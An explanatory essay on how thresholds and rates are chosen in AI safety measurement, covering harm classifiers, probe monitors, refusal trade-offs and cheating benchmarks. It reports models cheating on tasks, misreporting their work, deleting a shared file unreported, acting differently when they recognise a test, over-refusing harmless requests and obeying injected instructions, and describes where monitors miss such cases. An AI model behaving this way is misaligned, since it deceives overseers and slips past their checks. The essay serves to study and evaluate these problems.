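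OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that family of models, describes a system in which a fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower model then reasons about those conversations and blocks answers that break OpenAI's rules. On two of the three models, probes also run while the model is writing, and the system pauses the answer for a further check if their scores suggest harm.

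Operators need very low false positive rates because harmful requests, like wanted people in a crowd, are rare. If, hypothetically, one request in 1,000 is harmful and a classifier catches 80% of those, then at a false positive rate of 1%, 93% of its flags would be wrong, and at a rate of 0.1%, 56% would be. Each false flag either uses computing time on a second check or frustrates a user who did nothing wrong. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) write in *Reasoning's Razor* that practical use often requires a false positive rate below 1%.

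### Reasoning before the verdict

Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested whether classifiers work better when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They ran each model twice, once answering "Safe" or "Unsafe" immediately and once reasoning first. In both modes, the score was the probability the model gave to "Unsafe" rather than "Safe" as its verdict. The team measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, then raised the threshold until the classifier flagged no more than 1% of the safe texts and counted how many unsafe ones it still caught.

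Their main safety classifier was Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on about 128,000 labelled examples with written reasoning. They tested it on nine sets of texts, four made up of user requests and five of model answers. One of these, ToxicChat, comes from real conversations with a chatbot, while another, XSTest, is meant to expose systems that overreact to harmless text. The averages, weighted by the size of each set, were:

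| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| True positive rate at a 5% false positive rate | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| At 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| At 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| At 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |

Reasoning made the classifier more accurate at a threshold of 0.5 but cut its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by almost two thirds. Few operators could use the 0.5 threshold, because the classifier with reasoning wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe texts there. On XSTest, it caught 97% of the unsafe answers at 0.5 but none at a 1% false positive rate. Without reasoning, the classifier caught 78% at that false positive rate.

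The team attributes this to reasoning pushing scores towards 0 and 1. Without reasoning, many scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and so did many of the classifier's mistakes. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for texts the classifier misjudged. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 safe texts score above 0.99 (invented numbers). To flag at most ten of them, an operator has to set the threshold above 0.99, and the classifier then misses every unsafe text that scored 0.98.

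Chegini and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after each word and asked for the verdict at that point. One harmless request's score rose from 9% to 99% "unsafe" as the reasoning went on, and the average score of the false positives rose steadily. That average is weaker evidence than the spread of the scores, because false positives are harmless texts that ended up with high scores. Their average would tend to rise even if reasoning moved scores up and down at random.

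Much of the gap in the table comes from fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model caught 31.8% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 29.5% with reasoning, at a false positive rate of 1%. Fine-tuning raised the rate without reasoning and halved the rate with it. But fine-tuning can't be the whole cause, because three larger models built for reasoning had gaps of 18 to 24 percentage points, and the team didn't fine-tune those.

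In the table, AUROC at least favors the option that also does better at a strict threshold. It doesn't in the team's second task, detecting answers that their source documents don't support. Reasoning raised the AUROC of Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, from 0.843 to 0.876, and its accuracy from 72% to 83%. But its true positive rate fell from 46% to 35% at a 1% false positive rate, and rose slightly at 5%. The ROC curves with and without reasoning cross, as in the invented example of systems A and B, so the better choice depends on the threshold.

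Reasoning doesn't always hurt at strict thresholds. On a set of questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ-32B's true positive rate from 27% to 71% at a false positive rate of 1%. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it to 79%. On the safety tests, though, the average sometimes did worse than the scores without reasoning. Asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence from 0 to 100 worked badly with or without reasoning, and on several sets it identified no true positives at a 1% false positive rate. The stated numbers appear too coarse to set the threshold precisely.

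The models in the study have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models may handle uncertainty better, but small ones still matter because a classifier that checks every message has to be fast and cheap to run.

Martin and Roger (2026) report in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that Qwen3 classifiers that reasoned first outperformed those that answered at once when looking for harmful requests and dangerous actions by AI agents. The two results needn't conflict, because Martin and Roger use AUROC by default, and AUROC can rise while detection at a 1% false positive rate falls, as it did with Lynx-8B. Reasoning may also help more when the evidence is in an agent's actions than when it is in the wording of a single request.

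### None of 38 cases

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme gap between ranking and detection. It tested probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent using software tools encounters instructions planted by an outsider. The probes used the agent's activations just after it had read the planted text to predict whether it would obey. Gao ran each case up to ten times because the agent's behaviour varies. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

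Part of this gap comes from the unit of counting. The 0.92 measures how well the probe ranks single attempts, while the 38 are whole cases. A case counts as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts triggers the probe, so by the repeated-chances rule a 5% risk per attempt becomes 40% per case if the attempts are independent. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% per case therefore requires a much stricter threshold. Gao counts by case to represent a system that retries its tasks, and warns that this doesn't describe an agent that runs each task once. For the study's main monitors, the AUROC per case was only about 0.80.

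The procedure for setting the threshold also made it stricter than "5%" suggests. If a tester sets the threshold at the highest score in a set of independent safe cases, none of those cases raises a false alarm, so the reasoning behind the rule of 3 applies. For 95% confidence that no more than 5% of all safe cases would score above the threshold, the set needs at least 59 cases, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. A 10% limit takes 29 cases and a 1% limit takes 299. A larger set allows a somewhat lower threshold, and Gao's 100 cases allowed one at the second-highest score. On average, about 2% of new safe cases would score above it. The probe therefore caught none of the 38 at a false alarm rate closer to 2% than to 5%, and it raised no false alarms in 75 cases in the test. At the looser threshold meant for 10%, it caught four of the 38, again with no false alarms.

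The main monitors had the opposite problem. At thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, two of them raised false alarms in 14 and 15 of the 75 cases, or 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao calculates that chance would produce 14 or more only about once in 570 tests if the new cases were like the ones used to set the threshold. The new cases were evidently different, just as the UK laboratory's volunteers were apparently unlike the crowds in Essex. False alarms can also cluster. A third monitor, which used only the visible text, raised two false alarms at its 5% setting, both among the 14 safe cases set in a simulated Slack workspace.

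A large number of test records can hide a shortage of independent cases. In another benchmark, where agents use a customer management web application, Gao's test produced 2,237 scored moments from 173 runs. But it had only 23 independent safe tasks for setting the threshold, too few even for a 10% limit. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention because a 0% false alarm rate would look like a success.

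Probes did much better on the study's two other tasks. On the first, recognising high-stakes requests, a monitor that used only the text caught 38% of them at the 5% setting, while one that also used activations caught 64%, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of the other requests. On the second, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, adding activations raised the share caught from 61% to 72%. Gao explicitly does not argue that such monitors "universally fail". None of them reached the study's target of catching 80% at both settings, but that target was a choice, and a monitor that catches 64% might still be useful to an operator with nothing better.

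The AgentDojo result also comes from a small sample. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and labels the test insufficient because it had 38. Even if the cases were independent, the probe's true detection rate could be as high as about 8%. That would still be poor performance at this threshold, but the test covers only one small model and one kind of attack.

### Comparisons at the same false alarm rate

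Testers of face recognition compare products at the same false positive rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) does the same for harm monitors. It also compares them with the model's own refusals, because a monitor that flags only what the model would refuse anyway adds little protection.

They tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, reworded so that the harmful ones looked harmless and the harmless ones looked harmful. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they then set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless requests as the model had refused. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught about 40% of the harmful requests. Latent Guard, which compares a model's activations with those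 for known harmful and harmless requests, caught 23% using activations at the end of the request and 44% using those just before the reply.

All the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new requests that resembled the training examples, but on the reworded requests, the AUROC of Latent Guard at the end of the request was 0.62, not far above chance. A developer who tested only on familiar wording would have reported that Latent Guard was nearly perfect.

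The jump from 32% to 44% also overstates the gain for a typical model, because each figure is the median of a separate list of 15 results. When each model is compared with itself, the median gain is 7.4 percentage points. Activations just before the reply largely reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so the monitor reading them was mostly a more sensitive measure of that decision. The team also identified refusals by searching for set phrases, which missed many. Among 135 sampled replies that the search had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help.

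Matching the false alarm rates makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on which harmless requests set the threshold. Mishra and colleagues used some that sounded violent or criminal and others that were styled like manipulation attempts. When they set the threshold using only the first kind, several probes beat the model's refusals by 47 to 57 percentage points. At that threshold, one of these probes flagged 59% of the second kind, while the typical model had refused 4%. When they set the threshold using the second kind instead, the same probes did worse than the refusals. An operator would have to know which kind its users send more often.

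A matched comparison also covers only one point on each curve. Here that point was typically 4.5%, several times the 1% that Chegini and colleagues consider practical, and the monitors could rank differently at 1%.

### Giving the strict thresholds more weight

Some researchers want a summary that covers a range of thresholds, but only those that an operator might use. The usual AUROC gives equal weight to every percentage point of the false positive rate. The range from 0.1% to 1% makes up less than a hundredth of the axis, so a classifier could be useless there and barely lose anything. Martin and Roger use a log-scaled AUC for their strongest classifiers, following a definition that Anthropic published in 2025. It stretches the false positive axis so that each tenfold range has the same width, and covers only the rates from 0.1% to 10%:

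log-scaled AUC = (1 / ln 100) × ∫ TPR d(ln FPR), for FPR from 0.001 to 0.1

The result is an average true positive rate in which false positive rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as those from 1% to 10%. The fine-tuned Llama classifier's two modes differ much more on this measure than on AUROC, which was 0.884 without reasoning and 0.855 with it. Its log-scaled AUC from 0.1% to 5% was about 0.39 without reasoning and 0.17 with it, estimated by joining the published points with straight lines on the stretched axis.

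The log-scaled AUC is still an average, so it can hide the fact that two classifiers' curves cross. A classifier that catches 40% of harmful requests at every false positive rate in the range has a value of 0.40. A classifier that catches 20% at rates below 1% and 60% at rates above 1% has the same value. An operator with a false positive limit of 0.5% would catch twice as many harmful requests with the first classifier.

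The measure also rests on very few cases. With 1,000 harmless examples, the ten highest-scoring ones determine the results for false positive rates from 0.1% to 1%, which make up half of the measure. One of the sets Martin and Roger use has about 1,500 examples in all. Their 95% confidence interval for the measure is about 0.05 wide on that set, compared with 0.02 on a set of cyberattack requests drawn from a much larger collection.

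A related measure, the partial AUC, keeps the ordinary axis but cuts it off at a chosen false-alarm rate. Gao retrained the monitor that predicts refusals to maximise the area up to 10%. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more (81% instead of 78%) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%). Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that setting. However, a version trained for the 5% setting caught only 57%, down from 72%, so training for a narrow range doesn't reliably improve results within it. Gao treats the 10% result as exploratory because the test data had already been examined.

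### What laboratories report about their own classifiers

Published figures for deployed classifiers usually include a true positive rate or a false positive rate, but not both. OpenAI reports that the two-stage monitor for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. These are true positive rates on examples OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The system card gives no false positive rate or threshold beside them, so a reader can't tell whether the monitor would wrongly flag one harmless conversation in ten or one in 10,000.

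The more detailed figures show how little a second check can add. In cybersecurity, the monitor flagged 74.9% of cases by checking the prompt and 79.8% by checking the model's output. If the checks' errors were independent and a flag from either was enough, together they would catch about 95%. The overall figure of 80.6% suggests that they miss nearly all the same cases.

OpenAI also says that the cyber safeguards for its main GPT-5.6 model, Sol, block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than before. A stricter policy, a lower threshold or a better classifier could each produce this increase. The company acknowledges that the safeguards can inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry with a less capable model, but it doesn't report how often harmless users are affected.

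OpenAI does publish both kinds of error for the models' own refusals, before any monitor steps in. This table combines the biology results from the GPT-5.6 card with those from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026):

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk requests handled safely | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use requests handled safely | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
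| Harmless requests not refused | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Dual-use requests are those that could serve either research or a weapon. In the first row, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 look almost identical, but GPT-5.4 refused 30% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.5 only 8%. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the model became more helpful and slightly less safe, as if someone had moved a threshold. Astra is much safer and refuses only about one more harmless request in a hundred, which looks like a real improvement. OpenAI couldn't report a numerical threshold for a model's refusals, because there isn't one, but the pair of rates still gives the operating point.

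An outside test of Sol matches OpenAI's results on one of these rates but not the other. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts and refused 66% of high-risk ones. OpenAI reports 94.3% for severe-risk requests, but it counts a reply as safe if it avoids harmful content, even without a refusal. The two tests also used different prompts. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

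Laboratories that mention thresholds tend to describe them in words rather than numbers. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor for misaligned behaviour by the model, such as destructive changes the user didn't ask for, and says it set the thresholds "to be conservative". The Western Australian police used the same word for a high threshold that kept false alerts down. OpenAI seems to mean the opposite, a low threshold that reduces misses, since it adds that the monitor may still miss things. Without a number, readers can't tell from the word which error the operator is trying to avoid.

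In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and that its classifiers will still block some harmless uses. These classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a retrained classifier that triggers on "many fewer" harmless biology requests and still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use ones. That account covers both kinds of error, but "generally" could mean 99% or 80%.

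Anthropic has also said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. This figure is the share of all sessions with an alarm, right or wrong, though the headline presents it as a rate of absurd mistakes. If the share was close to 5% and one session in 1,000 was harmful (an invented figure), at most 2% of the alarms could have been correct. The rate per request would be lower, at about 0.5% if each session had ten requests and the alarms were independent.

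A small test by an anonymous author, seconds0, gave a very different figure. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%. Both figures could be right, because academic questions probably touch on biology and chemistry far more often than ordinary sessions do. The result may change, since Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time, but it suggests that a low average can hide frequent blocking of harmless questions from scientists and students.

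The false positive rate also depends on what the company means to block. Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block. Its biology classifier is meant to catch dual-use research, so flagging an honest virologist's question about such research counts as correct. A company can therefore lower its false positive rate by counting more research as dual-use, even if the classifier still blocks all the same questions.

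In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends a cautious threshold. When Fable 5's safeguards trigger, the request goes to a weaker model, Opus, so a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable without the safeguards, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it every time. If so, users are better off with Fable even at a high false alarm rate. Judging whether 5% is the right level would also require knowing how many more harmful requests the classifier catches at 5% than it would at 1%.

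## What choices lie behind a model's rate of refusals, cheating or harmful answers?

A chatbot's refusals have no numerical threshold, but the people who measure them still have to decide what counts as a refusal. They write a set of prompts or tasks, run the model on each one a certain number of times, and have a person or another language model grade the results. They then use a cut-off to turn each grade into a verdict such as "harmful", "refused" or "cheated". The published rate is the share of replies, or of whole runs, that get this verdict.

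### One set of grades, three rates

Suppose two models each answer 100 requests for help with something dangerous, and a judge sorts the answers into four grades (all counts are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful detail | 70 | 88 |
| Some harmful detail | 24 | 1 |
| Substantial but incomplete help | 4 | 2 |
| Fully usable help | 2 | 9 |

A tester who counts any harmful detail would report a rate of 30% for model A and 12% for model B. Counting only substantial or fully usable help gives 6% and 11%, and counting only fully usable help gives 2% and 9%. Most of model A's harmful answers contain only fragments, while most of model B's are fully usable. Counting only fully usable help suits a test of whether a beginner could follow the instructions. If attackers can piece together fragments from many answers, it makes more sense to count any harmful detail.

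The rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety results, on 1 December 2026. In one of its tests, attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. There was a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). That works out to about 17% per attack if the attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, writes instead that attacks succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which would mean about 14 of the 15 succeeded.

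Gray Swan also runs public competitions to break models' safeguards. One tally recorded 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. But 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once.

### How reliable is the judge?

The UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to look for cheating in the records of its cybersecurity tests. The institute revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, and used a set of cheats that people had found to estimate how many the monitor missed. It still treats the results as lower bounds. At NIST, people confirmed every successful cheat that the agency's detection tool reported, which removes false positives but doesn't find the cheats that the tool missed.

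*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to catch cheating on programming problems: an AI judge, a check for edited test files, and extra tests that the agent never saw. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests improved detection very little. Those tests can expose an agent that copied the expected answers into its code, but a buggy solution written without cheating may fail them too.

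Human reviewers can also get the harder cases wrong. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes skimming runs in which an automatic grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model's explanations were so plausible that the flags seemed to be false alarms. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used. A quick human review would have thrown out correct flags and made the model look more honest than it was.

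*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the problem by planting shortcuts in coding tasks and automatically detecting when an agent takes one. This makes the count reliable for the planted shortcuts, though it could miss other shortcuts that an agent finds.

Testers often defend a judge by giving its agreement with a person, and this figure has the same defect as accuracy. Suppose a person and an AI judge each flag 50 of 1,000 runs, but only 25 of those are the same runs. (These counts are also invented.) They agree on 95% of the runs even though they dispute half of each other's flags. If they had flagged 5% each at random, they would have agreed on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

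kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

A judge's errors distort low rates far more than high ones. If r is the true share of runs with cheating, and TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates, then:

measured rate = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

If a judge catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, a model that never cheats has a measured cheating rate of 2%. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has a measured rate of 2.9%, and more than two thirds of its flagged runs are honest. A model that cheats in 60% of runs has a measured rate of 54.8%, which is close enough to the true rate for most purposes.

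### Cheating rates from 0.3% to 37%

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that require finding a hidden piece of text. Under the basic instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. In two earlier audits, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its records from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and the Meerkat study found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

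Part of the gap arises because Kouremetis divides by the runs that passed, while NIST divides by all its records. The models in Kouremetis passed 41.5% of runs and passed 26.1% without cheating, so passes with cheating made up 15.4% of all runs. That is still about 50 times NIST's rate. NIST analysed records it had collected for other purposes, so the models, their internet access and the detection methods may all have differed.

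| | What counts | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, on Cybench | Successful cheating that people confirmed | Record of a run | 0.3% |
| Kouremetis | Passing with the help of cheating | Pass | 37.1% |
| The same runs, recalculated | Passing with the help of cheating | Run | 15.4% |
| AISI, five models | Attempted cheating, successful or not | Run | 7.8% to 14.1% |

The AISI rates come from 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the institute's results. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 and Claude Mythos Preview in about 37. If the runs were independent, the gap between 67 and 60 could easily be chance, but the gap between 67 and 37 probably isn't. Another test, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models the chance to skip checks or tamper with the grading, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.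 The two tests used different tasks and definitions of cheating, so their almost identical top rates don't show that the models are equally dishonest.

### A few words in the prompt

Small changes to the instructions can change the rate more than switching models does. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to show its ability at chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. When Hoang defined "your own ability" in the instructions as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the program in none of five games. The rate clearly fell from near 100%, but five games are too few to show that the cheating stopped, since a true rate of up to 45% would be compatible with none in five.

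Hoang suggests that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. If so, the first result reflects the prompt's ambiguity. This would explain why the model used the program but not why it didn't mention doing so.

Kouremetis found that explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% on the study's own measure, although cheating rose in four models. Those increases are weak evidence because each model attempted each task only once under each prompt. Each model therefore had only 23 of the study's 1,518 runs under a given prompt, so one more cheat raised its rate by over four percentage points.

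### A model that refuses everything

A model that refused every request would never give a harmful answer, but it would be useless. A harm rate therefore needs to be read alongside the rate at which the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. OpenAI's biology results include both rates, so readers can work out what each new model gained and lost.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1.5 more unsafe replies per hundred severe-risk requests than GPT-5.5, and 7.2 fewer refusals per hundred harmless requests. If one biology request in 1,000 were a severe risk (an invented share), Sol would give 15 more unsafe replies per million requests than GPT-5.5 and about 72,000 fewer wrongful refusals, or 4,800 refusals avoided for each extra unsafe reply. GPT-6 Astra would give 55 fewer unsafe replies than Sol and about 11,000 more wrongful refusals, or 200 extra refusals for each unsafe reply prevented.

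Someone who would accept up to 1,000 wrongful refusals to prevent one unsafe reply should therefore welcome both changes, while someone who would accept up to 10,000 should object to the first. The real ratios may be quite different, because test requests about biology are probably harder to judge than everyday ones.

A model could still score well on both its refusal rate and its rate of harmful answers by always replying vaguely, because a vague reply contains no harmful detail and doesn't count as a refusal. To catch this, testers have to grade whether the replies to harmless requests are useful.

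Cheating has a similar trade-off, because an agent can avoid cheating by giving up. GPT-6 Astra lost all five games once it stopped using the chess program. Kouremetis reports the rate of honest passes as well as the rate of cheating, so readers can distinguish an honest, capable model from one that failed without cheating.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The tracker's most widely quoted result is for reward hacking, the usual term for this kind of cheating. Gray Swan ran 20 models on what it calls "ordinary tasks" and reported how often each one cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

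Faisal counts three kinds of behaviour as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it. Many people would call that careless or destructive rather than cheating. AISI counts an action as cheating only if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, so its verdict on the deletion would depend on how the instructions were worded.

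Each rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, so every scenario has 4% of the weight, whether agents do that kind of task daily or almost never. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 4.1%. A model could get that figure by cheating almost every time in one scenario and hardly ever elsewhere, or by cheating about once in 25 runs in every scenario. In the first case, a company could avoid most of the cheating by keeping the model away from one kind of task, but that wouldn't work in the second. Faisal describes the 0.8% as a share of scenarios, which can't be right, because 0.8% of 25 scenarios is a fifth of one scenario.

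The lowest rates may depend on very few runs. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had a single variant, each model would have 125 runs, and one cheat would produce a rate of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate of 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably had several variants, but the number of cheats behind the 0.8% must still be small. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, just short of Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0%, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain.

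The gap between the top and bottom models, however, is unlikely to come from scenario weights or grading errors. Each scenario can add at most 4 percentage points to a model's overall rate, so Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates in the 25 scenarios add up to about 20%, so its rate can't be much above 20% in any one of them. Reweighting the scenarios could therefore reverse the ranking only if nearly all the weight went to the nine or fewer in which Gemini might not have cheated. If the two models were equally dishonest, the graders would have had to miss nearly 99% of Astra's cheats or wrongly flag more than 60% of Gemini's honest runs.

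So in these scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash does cheat far more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Neon, from the same developer as Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheats about an eighth as often, so the difference doesn't extend to whole companies. It doesn't extend to safety in general either, since Google's newest models were among the hardest to take over with hidden instructions. InternetUA reports a 2.3% chance that Gemini 4 Argon gives way within 15 attacks.

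Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which could give it a reason to please them, but it says it pays for the public tests itself. It also publishes the results for each model and test environment, so buyers can give more weight to the environments that resemble their own work.

### From 25 scenarios to ordinary use

A scenario that measures cheating must contain something to exploit, and many real tasks may not, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% rate doesn't mean it cheats on most of the work people give it. If one real task in 20 offered a similar opportunity (an invented share), the model would cheat on about 3% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra on 0.04%.

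Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. These reports can't supply the missing rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the users gave their agents, but they do show how much the definition of cheating matters. An AI classifier labelled 6% of them as reward hacking. Adding destructive actions and unauthorised access, which can count as cheating in Gray Swan's test, would raise the share to between 17% and 30%, depending on how much the labels overlap.

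Agents that work in teams may also behave differently from agents working alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. A company that runs hundreds of agents with a shared record could therefore see far more cheating than a test of single agents would suggest.

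Minor cheating may matter as a warning even where it does little damage. Cawley (2026) reports this argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and research that Anthropic published in August gives it some support. According to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It is riskier to infer good behaviour elsewhere from little cheating in one test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the GPT-6.2 Astra model that leads Gray Swan's ranking, carried out forbidden attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. GPT-6.2 Astra may have improved, but a low cheating rate on everyday tasks can't establish that.

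A low rate may also mean that the model has recognised the test. In an environment built to elicit cheating, peralice added one line saying it was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, though Gray Swan found the two equal. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a coding task that wasn't designed to elicit cheating, and peralice tentatively thinks it exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

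In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra raises the related worry that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. This should stop a model from learning those scenarios, but not from recognising that it is being tested.

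## What choices lie behind a score for what a model can do?

Developers and governments use capability scores to judge what work a model can take over and how much harm it could do. The best-known score is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

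The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### How METR turns results into hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for two people who took two hours and eight hours, that is four hours). Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers rescore runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results. With p for the chance of success, t for the length of the task and H for the 50% horizon, the curve is:

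ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H / t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, and s is how much they fall each time the task length doubles. When t equals H, the right side is zero, so p is 50%.

The choice of 50% has a large effect. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling (an assumed slope), the same model has all of these horizons:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
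| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 54 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

METR's results for earlier models suggest that a slope of 0.6 is reasonable. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of 0.56. The figures for the older o3, 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, imply 0.63. The newest models may have a different slope on the new tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and at the recent rate of doubling it would take about eight months to reach the current 50% horizon.

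The last row of the table is the least reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If one task in 50 were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on eight-minute tasks might therefore do nearly as well on 30-minute tasks.

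Even the 50% horizon is much less precise than it looks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The old task collection had few very long tasks, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks extend that range, but someone still has to determine how long they take people.

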